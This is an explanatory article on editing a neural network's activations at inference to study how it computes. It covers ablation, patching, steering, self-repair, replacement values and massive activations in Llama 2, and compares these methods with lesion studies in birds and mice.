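# Editing activations at inference to study how a trained neural network computes

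## Weights, activations and edits made during a forward pass

An activation edit changes the internal values that a trained neural network computes while processing an input, but leaves its weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. In experiments, researchers edit an internal value, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. Most of this work is in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand. Most of the networks studied are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models.

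### What a transformer computes

A network's weights are the numbers, set by training, that define what the network computes. An activation is a value the network computes internally for a particular input. The "attention weights" in a transformer are activations despite their name, because they differ from input to input. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Training also uses a backward pass, in which an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a loss (a score for how wrong the output was) would change with each weight. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

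Language models take in text as tokens, which, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, can be whole words or smaller word pieces. In an image model a token is a patch of the image. The transformer looks up a vector for each token, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a running sum: the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer updates the stream x at position i like this:

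```
u_i      = x_i + (outputs of all attention heads at position i)
x_i_next = u_i + MLP(u_i)
```

An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream at each position by one matrix to get a "value" vector, mixes the value vectors from different positions in proportions that depend on the input, multiplies the mixture by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, is made up of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector of outgoing weights by the result, and adds the product to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

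In a language model, an attention head at position i takes input from that position and earlier ones, while the MLP works on position i alone (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). So a change at one position can reach later positions only through attention, and it can't reach earlier ones. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score per possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the input, and runs the network again.

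### Dynamics over layers and tokens

"Dynamics" here means how activations change across the layers of one forward pass, and across the passes that generate successive tokens. It does not include how weights change during training. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, point out that transformers lack the built-in time of recurrent networks, so the layer number stands in for it. *Curved Inference* (2025) similarly treats the residual stream as a path through a vector space, with each layer's update as a step. The steps look fairly regular. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that individual coordinates of the stream correlate above 0.8 from one step to the next, even in the earliest layers. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier findings that a linear map almost perfectly transforms one layer's representation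 into the next layer's.

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes across a model's layers from changes during training. They ran 96 long documents through 8 trained models with the weights held fixed. At each layer, they measured how far a document's average representation was from that of the other documents, and how many directions its tokens spread over. When they plotted these two measurements, the trained models' paths entered one small region after a median 11% of the depth and stayed there. Most of 156 runs with random weights inside the layers drifted away from that region. They treat the training step as a separate parameter that determines where the paths end up.

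Observing a regular path doesn't show which of the activations along it the output depends on, so researchers intervene to find out.

When a model generates text, an edit can influence later tokens in two ways. It may change which token the program selects, and it may change the attention keys and values at the edited position, which most programs store for heads at later positions to use. If the program recomputes the keys and values without the edit, the edit can influence later text only by changing the selected token.

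### The edit as a formula

A network cut at some point can be written as y = g(h(x)), where h is the computation before the cut and g is the computation after it. An activation edit replaces h(x) with another value h′ before g runs, so the output becomes g(h′), with g unchanged. This form is exact when h(x) is the whole residual stream at some depth. When h(x) is the output of a single head or neuron, g also depends on the rest of the stream, and the fuller form is g(h(x), r(x)), where r(x) is everything the edit leaves alone.

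In software, an edit is a small function attached to a layer, usually under the name "hook":

```
def edit(output):                  # runs whenever layer 12 finishes
    output[position] = new_value   # h(x) becomes h'
    return output                  # layer 13 receives the edited value

hook = model.layers[12].on_output(edit)
logits = model.forward(tokens)
hook.remove()                      # the next pass is unedited
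```

The kinds of edit differ mainly in where h′ comes from.

- Ablation replaces an activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset.
- Patching replaces it with the activation that the same component computed for a different input.
- Relocation moves an activation from the token position where it arose to another one, for instance to an extra token.
- Steering adds a multiple of some chosen direction to the activation.
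- A disturbance shifts the activation at a chosen depth so that the researcher can follow how the shift grows or fades.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example of patching. Their network classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They stored the first MLP's output while the network processed a recording of a vacuum cleaner, then substituted it for the same MLP's output while the network processed a recording of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction switched. In the notation above, x is the rain recording and h′ is the stored vacuum-cleaner activation.

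The formula allows h′ to be a value the network would never compute. Fernando and Guitchounts laid a grid over the plane in which the residual stream varies most and replaced the input to an attention layer with points from that grid.

### Three separate conditions

"At inference", "with frozen weights" and "without training" are separate conditions, and a method can meet any one of them but fail another. People often use these phrases to describe an activation edit as though they were one condition.

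The first condition is that the change takes effect while the trained network is in use. The second is that the model's own weights stay fixed, so a researcher can attribute a changed output to the edit and not to a changed network. The third is that nobody runs backpropagation, either during the pass or beforehand to prepare the edit.

Methods that edit activations can use gradients without changing the model's weights. The simplest way to compute a steering vector, DiffMean, needs no gradients. It subtracts the average activation on examples without some trait from the average on examples with it. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares such vectors with vectors fitted to a training objective by gradient descent. Both kinds are added to the activations in the same way at inference. ReFT, LoFiT and JoLA take training further. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila,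 Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes them as interventions trained on an ordinary fine-tuning loss while the model stays frozen. Gradient descent can also search for a direction that represents a given variable. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what a patch would do, by multiplying the difference between two stored activations by the gradient of the output measure. That takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and changes no weights.

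Test-time adaptation fails the second condition instead. It updates a deployed network, usually because the incoming data differ from the training data, as when images are taken in fog or snow. *SURGEON* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop for each batch of unlabelled inputs: run the batch forward, compute a loss that needs no labels, backpropagate and update the weights. One common loss is the entropy of the predictions, which falls as the predictions become more confident. TENT uses this loss to update only the normalisation layers, which rescale activations. BN-stat re-estimates only the running means and deviations stored in those layers. This needs no backpropagation, but it still changes stored numbers that define what the network computes. EcoTTA freezes the original network and updates small networks attached to it.

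| Method | Takes effect at inference | Model's own weights | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, ablation, DiffMean steering | yes | fixed | none |
| Steering with a trained vector, ReFT | yes | fixed | beforehand, to fit the edit |
| Attribution patching | no edit takes place, only an estimate | fixed | one backward pass |
| BN-stat | yes | stored statistics change | none |
| TENT | yes | normalisation layers change | on each batch |
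| EcoTTA | yes | fixed, added networks change | on each batch |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no, it comes before | change | throughout |

Even when a model's weights are frozen, gradient descent can train an edit to its activations. What it learns is then stored in the edit rather than in the model's own weights, so "the weights were frozen" does not mean that nothing was trained.

### When an activation edit equals a weight edit

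Patching changes activations during one forward pass, while a weight edit changes the function the network computes on every pass. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) starts from this difference. The two operations still sometimes produce exactly the same numbers.

A linear layer outputs Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix, h is the layer's input, and b is a constant vector called the bias. Adding a vector v with strength m gives Wh + b + mv, which is what the layer would output if its bias were b + mv. Steering with one fixed vector at every position is therefore a bias change, as Xu and colleagues note. It makes little difference if the layer has no bias, since Elhage and colleagues point out that the weights can include a bias if one dimension of the stream always equals one.

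Ablating a neuron works similarly. Each neuron adds its activation times its outgoing weights to the MLP's output, so setting either the activation or the weights to zero removes its contribution. Holding the activation at a constant c is equivalent to zeroing the outgoing weights and adding c times their old values to the bias. Khemais proves a more general version that also covers removing a direction from the output of an attention head. The component computes its activation before applying the output matrix, so removing the direction from the activation has the same effect as removing it from the matrix. The result covers one component at a time and requires the program to recompute everything downstream of the edit.

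One might expect the equivalence to stop at edits that depend on the input. It doesn't quite. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, score an activation x for some concept with a quadratic function and push x along the gradient of the score. The edited activation is

```
x' = x + α(2Px + p) = (I + 2αP)x + αp
```

where the matrix P and the vector p come from the fitted score, I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength. The push differs from token to token because x does. But the whole expression is affine, meaning a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector, and if x is the output of a linear layer Wh + b, then the weights (I + 2αP)W and the bias (I + 2αP)b + αp reproduce the edit exactly. Zhu and Khalili also prove where this ends: among smooth scores, only polynomials of degree two or less give an affine edit of this kind.

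Whether an edit can be built into the weights depends on whether a single affine formula describes it for every input and position. No such formula exists for an edit made only at the fifth token, or for one that switches on when a detector fires. Patching usually has none either, because it inserts a value from a particular second input at a particular place. It may be possible to find weights that imitate the patch on one input, but those weights would also apply to every other input.

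Where the edit is made also matters, because of the running sum. Adila and colleagues consider a block that outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is the MLP's contribution. Retraining the MLP's output matrix can rescale F(x) but not x, while multiplying the stream after the sum rescales both. Suppose x is a single number and F returns x when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the sum turns an input of −1 into −2. No rescaling of F can do that, because F(−1) is zero and the output stays at −1.

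For small changes, editing activations and changing weights have similar but not identical effects. Adila and colleagues find that, to first order, an edit just before the MLP can mimic changes to its input matrices but misses a term needed to mimic changes to its output matrix. An edit after the MLP can supply that term. Their trained edits to the full stream came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average across tasks and models, while training 0.04% as many parameters. But two networks can have similar accuracy and still compute their answers differently, so this result doesn't justify studying the edited network to learn how the fine-tuned one works, or the reverse.

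## What holding the weights fixed isolates, and what still moves

The edited and unedited runs share their weights, their input and everything the network computes before the edit, so any difference in the output is an effect of the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this using a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each one is a fixed function of its causes. Each activation is a variable, and an edit disconnects one activation from its causes and sets it to a value the researcher chose. Scientists usually have to infer which variables cause which, but McGrath and colleagues write that for a neural network "we know the causal model with complete certainty", because the causal model is the program itself.

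The conclusion covers only one input and one replacement value. A general claim requires averaging over many inputs, and a different replacement value can have a different effect. If the program picks tokens at random, even two unedited runs can produce different text, so researchers compare logits or use the same random seed in both runs.

If a researcher instead removed the component and trained the network again from scratch, the new network might start from a different random seed. Even with the same seed, the missing component would change the gradients, so training would take a different path. The other weights could also adjust to compensate for the missing component. None of this can happen while the weights are fixed. Training several networks and averaging the results reduces the influence of the seed, but the weights in each network can still compensate.

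### Two units that carry the same signal

Take a network with two internal units, both of which carry a signal s. The task is to output s.

```
h1 = s,   h2 = s
y  = w1·h1 + w2·h2

trained weights w1 = 1, w2 = 0:      y = 1·s + 0·s = s
h1 set to zero, weights fixed:       y = 1·0 + 0·s = 0
h1 set to zero, network retrained:   w2 moves from 0 to 1, so y = s
```

During retraining the loss is (w2·s − s)². Its gradient with respect to w2 is 2(w2 − 1)s², so training raises w2 until it reaches 1. The weight w1 gets no gradient because h1 is always zero.

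Zeroing h1 with the weights fixed destroys the output, which shows that this network uses h1. The task doesn't require h1, however, because h2 carries the same signal, s, and retraining without h1 restores the output. If h2 had carried noise instead, retraining would have failed, which would have shown that h1 is the only source of s.

The example also shows why the seed matters. Any weights with w1 + w2 = 1 solve the task. Since h1 and h2 are always equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A network that starts with equal weights ends at 0.5 and 0.5. It gives the same output as the original network on every input, but zeroing h1 halves that output instead of destroying it.

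### Silencing a brain region and destroying it

Neuroscientists can silence a brain region temporarily or destroy it permanently, and the results sometimes disagree. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, did both to a region called Nif in zebra finches. Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, the region that probably generates the timing of the song. The researchers injected Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song was severely degraded and resembled the unstructured sounds of young birds just starting to learn. Muscimol injected slightly above Nif had no such effect. The researchers also destroyed Nif in five birds, and when those birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much like those they sang before.

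The birds hadn't sung between losing Nif and recovering their song, so they couldn't have relearned it through practice. Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds where this succeeded, spontaneous activity in HVC collapsed at once and came back over several hours. By the second day, the song had reliably returned to its old form, and HVC's activity during singing had largely recovered. They propose that HVC can produce the song without information from Nif, but that a sudden loss of excitatory input stops it from working until its neurons readjust. Similarly, silencing motor cortex in rats disrupted a learned sequence of lever presses, even though rats can still perform the sequence after permanent damage to motor cortex.

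A brief intervention also disturbs the circuits downstream of its target, so the effect on behaviour can overstate what the target contributes. How much it disturbs them depends on the method. For example, *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond light pulses aimed at Nif's nerve endings in HVC left the song of four birds intact.

In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) call a region "permissive" if other regions need its input to keep working but it supplies no information that the task depends on, and "instructive" if it does supply such information. An artificial network can contain permissive components too. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, b + t − 1), where t is a signal between 0 and 1 from elsewhere and b is a constant 1 from the component under study. Normally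 the unit outputs t. If a researcher sets b to zero, the unit outputs zero for every t, so the signal is lost even though the edited component never carried it. A network with frozen weights also cannot recover from the edit as HVC did, so it stays like a bird just after the injection, however many inputs it processes.

Quintana and colleagues also found a case that looks more like the two-unit network. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns, then silenced the primary visual cortex, V1, on a third of the trials, which made detection much worse. They then kept V1 silent for whole sessions on six consecutive days, and by the first full day the mice had recovered most of their performance. When they went back to brief silencing, the deficit returned on the first day. If a downstream region had simply adapted to the loss of V1, brief silencing should no longer have impaired detection.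 They conclude that V1 is the circuit mice use by default, though other regions can take over, much as h2 can take over from h1 once the weights change.

### The case for retraining

Leaving the weights fixed may give misleading answers. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) evaluated methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. The usual test was to delete the top-ranked pixels and see how far accuracy fell. They objected that an image with most of its pixels deleted is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may fail because the image is unfamiliar, even if the remaining pixels contain enough information. The same worry applies to activation edits, because a network's later layers were trained only on activations that its earlier layers produced.

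Their alternative, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average value of each colour channel. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from random weights on the modified images, five times for each ranking method and each fraction of pixels removed. Because the new network sees the average value throughout training, it can learn to ignore it. Removing the pixels that a good ranking puts first should lower accuracy faster than removing pixels at random.

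A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs reached 76.68% accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Under ROAR, their remove-and-retrain test, several popular methods for ranking pixels by importance did no better than a random ranking.

The gap between 0.5% and 63.53% shows that a collapse after deletion doesn't prove the information is gone. But unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. The original network may rely on details spread over many pixels, while the retrained networks learned to use the cues that survive in the remaining tenth. In that case, the original network did depend on the deleted pixels, even though the task doesn't require them.

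One of Hooker and colleagues' own tests brings this out. They generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

```
x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10        label: whether z > 0
```

The vector a is zero outside the first four features, d spreads a random distractor η over all sixteen, and ε is noise. They then used the worst possible ranking, which puts the twelve uninformative features on top. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, but with retraining it didn't fall until they had removed all twelve and started on the informative ones. They consider this a failure of the test without retraining, because that test makes a terrible ranking look good.

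The distractor η is roughly ten times as large as the signal, so a linear model has to cancel it out, and the uninformative features help it do so. Removing one of them leaves part of η uncancelled. The test without retraining therefore correctly detected that the fitted model relied on features that carry no information about the label. It is a good test of which features the fitted model uses, but not of which ones are informative.

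Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate isn't the one whose pixels they ranked. They argue that ROAR is still useful because if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. *GANMEX (2020)*, which proposes another way to rank pixels, replies that deletion without retraining measures a particular model, whereas ROAR measures a series of new models and so mostly identifies the key features of the dataset. Also, if two features carry the same information, accuracy after retraining may not fall until both are removed, as in the two-unit example. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain (2023)* found a persistent bias in ROAR related to how blurry a ranking is.

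Retraining changes the weights, so it doesn't show how the original network computes. Vision researchers face a choice between editing and retraining when they add extra "register" tokens to a model, and they have done both. An edit may still give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, so researchers need to test whether the edited activations resemble ones the network produces by itself.

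### How later activations respond

Although the weights stay fixed, every activation downstream of an edit can change. McGrath and colleagues distinguish an edit's total effect from its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream responds. The direct effect is the change when all other activations stay at their unedited values, so that the edit reaches the logits only through the running sum in the residual stream. One would expect ablating an important layer to have a total effect at least as large as its direct effect, since later layers also lose an input they might depend on.

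McGrath and colleagues found that when one attention layer is ablated, later layers often compensate, an effect called self-repair. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer raised that logit more than it had before the ablation, and some late MLP layers that normally lower it did so less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier hypothesis attributed self-repair to dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

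In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the measurement to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in every model family they tested, mostly in later layers, but it varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

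Some of this needs no response from any other head or MLP. Before the last matrix turns the residual stream into logits, the network divides the stream by a scaling factor S proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S drops to a smaller value S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with nothing but this rescaling after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

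```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect)
```

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head loses a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length offsets more than half of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, S was measured on the tokens where the head mattered most. S shrank on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero. Averaged over heads, the rescaling made up for around 30% of the direct effect, a figure reported as a rough indication.

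An edit to one property of an activation can change others. Suppose a stream has two coordinates, 3 and 4. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8. Setting the 3 to zero reduces the length to 4, and the rescaled values become 0 and 1. The next layer therefore receives a different value for the second coordinate, even though the researcher edited only the first. Changing only the length also has a side effect. If the researcher doubles the whole stream, the next layer receives the same rescaled input and produces the same output, but that output is added to a stream twice as long, so it is half as large relative to the stream.

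### Backups and counterweights

The best-known case of self-repair is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads known as name movers help write that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. It was 2.57 in the intact model, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28. When they also removed eight backup heads identified in earlier work, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from the separate removals. Brain lesions can show a similar pattern. According to *Methods matter*, animals recover voluntary eye movements after losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but not after losing both.

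A small change to the two-unit network reproduces this. Let y = h1 + h2 with both weights fixed at 1, and let h2 compute s − h1. When h1 = s, h2 is zero and ablating it does nothing. When a researcher zeroes h1, h2 becomes s and the output stays the same without any retraining. Only zeroing both units removes the output. So "ablating h1 had no effect" doesn't imply that the intact network wasn't using h1. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement that takes one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore rank heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed, a form of interaction between components. This ranking recovered the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model.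 When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a "backup" unit does not switch on when another unit is removed. Halving the other unit's output, h1, from s to s/2 can test this. A backup unit that computes h2 = s − h1 then outputs s/2, while a switch outputs either nothing or all of s. Zeroing h1 can't distinguish the two, because both then output s.

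Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. They varied the true-or-false signal in those neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the signal, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. For a later component r they fitted

```
contribution of r = own_r + γ_r·λ
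```

with own_r and γ_r constant. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these it was negative, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Many counterweights push against the correct verdict in the intact model and push less as the signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as they weakened the signal and then reversed it. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at doses they had held out, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

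This is good evidence against a switch, at least for this task and these components. It's weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, as Ahmad and colleagues say, and the response flattens once the dose goes past −1. They also picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to other components may not hold elsewhere. Their account doesn't contradict Gong and colleagues' finding of dormant heads. In the modified two-unit network, h2 contributes nothing when h1 is intact, but it still depends on h1. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures come from different tasks and measures, and shifting a neuron or two probably changes the stream's length less than deleting a whole head.

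Later layers also partly cancel the output of earlier ones when no activations have been edited. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). When they scaled one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. An edit in one of these models is therefore subject to a correction that is already part of normal processing. This can't fully explain self-repair, though, because GPT-2 has the backup heads but doesn't show this pattern.

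*Causal Interventions*, a set of notes on these methods, calls a single ablation a lower bound on one kind of causal role because compensation can hide part of the effect, but this holds only if later components compensate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare self-repair to the zebra finch case because in both the measured effect combines the target's role with the response of everything else. But self-repair makes the target look less important than it was, while the collapse of HVC made Nif look more important. Holding all later activations at their unedited values removes both distortions, but it leaves only the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect, even though ablating them changes the output a great deal.

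## Replacing an activation with zero or its average

A transformer has no value that means "this component is absent". Later layers use whatever numbers they receive, so a researcher who wants to remove a head or a neuron has to replace its output with some other value, and the choice affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero, the seemingly obvious choice, to be a neutral state for a component.

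### A unit that carries a constant and a signal

Suppose a unit has the value h = 50 + s, where s is a signal that averages zero over the dataset. A later layer subtracts 50 and adds another signal, t.

```
h = 50 + s
y = (h − 50) + t

with s = 1 and t = 2:
unedited                    y = (51 − 50) + 2 = 3
h set to zero               y = (0 − 50) + 2  = −48
h set to its average, 50    y = (50 − 50) + 2 = 2
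```

The signal contributes 1 to the output, and setting h to its average lowers the output by 1. Zeroing h lowers it by 51, because the later layer still subtracts the 50 that the unit normally supplies. Zeroing h would lower the output by 50 even if s were always zero and the unit carried no information about the input. Ranking units by how much zeroing them lowers the output would put this one near the top.

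*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its mean over a reference dataset and its deviation from that mean on the current input. Zeroing removes both parts, while inserting the mean removes only the deviation. Zeroing can still be the right choice if the question is how well a model performs without the whole head, as in *Thinking Sparks!*.

The average also depends on the dataset. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation deletes information that varies across the dataset and preserves information that is constant. Suppose every input is a sentence in which one person gives something to another. A head's average over these sentences may still indicate that a name comes next, so inserting that average removes only what differs between sentences. Using an average over general text would probably remove the information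 that a name comes next as well.

### Values from other inputs, noise and the best constant

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the value the same component computed for a randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation uses a matched input instead, such as the same sentence with one name changed. McGrath and colleagues think resampling is probably the most principled method, because it inserts only values that the network actually produces. They also explain that mean ablation averages the activations and then measures one effect, while resampling measures the effect of each replacement and then averages the effects.

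In the example above the two methods agree. If s is +1 or −1 equally often, resampling h gives an output of 3 or 1, which averages to 2. They come apart if the later layer squares the signal:

```
y = (h − 50)² + t,   s = +1 or −1,   t = 2

unedited                    y = 1 + 2 = 3   (for either sign)
h set to its average, 50    y = 0 + 2 = 2
h resampled (49 or 51)      y = 1 + 2 = 3
```

Now the output depends only on the size of s, not its sign, and that size never changes. It therefore makes no difference which input h came from, so resampling correctly shows no effect. Mean ablation gives a loss of 1 only because it inserts 50, a value the unit never produces.

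*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. In the squared example, this is 49 or 51, and either does no damage. If even the best constant hurts the predictions, the component must have been supplying something that varies with the input. The method leaves the first token position unedited because the activation there is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input to remove.

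Researchers can also replace an activation with a noisy one. They can add random numbers to the input token vectors and use the activation that results, or draw the replacement from a Gaussian distribution with the activation's own mean and spread. When the noise is large, the experiment measures how fragile the computation is more than what information the component carries.

| Replacement | What it removes | What the damage measures |
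|---|---|---|
| Zero | the constant and the variation | dependence on the component's whole output |
| Average over a dataset | the variation across that dataset | dependence on how this input differs from the average |
| Value from a random input | the match between value and input | dependence on having this input's own value |
| Value from a matched input | whatever differs between the two inputs | dependence on that difference |
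| Noise | precision, and the signal too if the noise is large | sensitivity to disturbance |
| Best constant | all information about the input | the loss that no constant can prevent |

The choice of replacement also matters in real models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested circuits, small sets of components that should account for a particular prediction. When the circuit itself was replaced, the results for zero, the average and resampled values were within seven points of each other. When the circuit was kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the average and 3% with resampled values. Zero was the mildest replacement here, the opposite of the toy example, which *Through the Looking Glass* attributes to something unrelated to the circuit. Researchers therefore can't correct for zeroing by assuming that it always exaggerates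 the effect.

The choice of replacement value can also change how components rank. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads in GPT-2 small with four replacement values. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time in the intact model scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with Gaussian noise and 0.753 with the average. Their own method, which ranks heads after removing the name movers, gave stable results across all four. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often don't explicitly state the replacement value, the output measure or the reference dataset.

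### Four numbers in Llama 2

The unit with a constant of 50 has a close counterpart in real language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few coordinates of the residual stream are enormously larger than the rest. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, on a short input, at most four of roughly 40,000 activations at a middle layer qualify. The largest is around 2,000 or more, while the median is about 0.2. They all lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

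Sun, Chen and colleagues edited these activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the forward pass run normally. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better) and accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Edit | Llama 2 7B, perplexity on WikiText | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity on WikiText | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
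|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing a handful of activations left the models unable to predict text, with accuracy roughly at chance. Setting the same activations to their averages over 100 other text sequences had almost no effect. As a control, zeroing the same number of activations of about median size didn't hurt performance either. But this control makes much smaller changes, such as moving 0.2 to zero. The comparison with the average is more informative because it edits the same activations while preserving the constant part of their values.

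Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as biases, like the constant b in Wh + b. The zeroing result shows that the model depends on these activations being large, and the averaging result shows that they don't have to vary from one input to another.

At the same position in Llama 2 7B, the two largest activations were 2,556.8 ± 141.0 and −1,507.0 ± 83.0 across inputs. Their typical fluctuation is hundreds of times the median activation, but only about 5.5% of their own average values. If their magnitudes rise and fall together, the rescaling before each layer removes the fluctuation, because it divides the stream by a length that these two coordinates almost entirely determine. The results are about 0.86 and −0.51 whether both magnitudes are at their average or 5.5% higher. The same division shrinks every other coordinate at that token to nearly zero. Zeroing the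 massive activations therefore also makes the token's remaining coordinates much larger after rescaling, which may cause some of the collapse.

Other models don't always need the constant. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the edits on a much wider range of models, this time with the usual beginning-of-sequence token at the start of each text. Inserting the average was harmless in almost all of them. Zeroing had very different effects:

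| Model | WikiText perplexity, unedited | WikiText perplexity, massive activations at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Even two sizes of Gemma 3 differ. Owen and colleagues looked for a way to predict which models collapse, but found only a weak pattern, with exceptions, in how abruptly the activations rise and fall across layers. When zeroing has no effect, the model may not use the constant, or later layers may make up for its loss through self-repair. The size of an activation therefore does not reliably indicate its importance.

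### From massive activations to attention sinks

Massive activations tend to occur at attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention although they carry little relevant content. The softmax function makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when no token is useful. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention in Llama 2 7B starts to concentrate on the tokens with massive activations in layer 3, right after those activations appear. Their contribution to a head's output is nearly the same at every position and for different texts, so it works like a constant added to that output.

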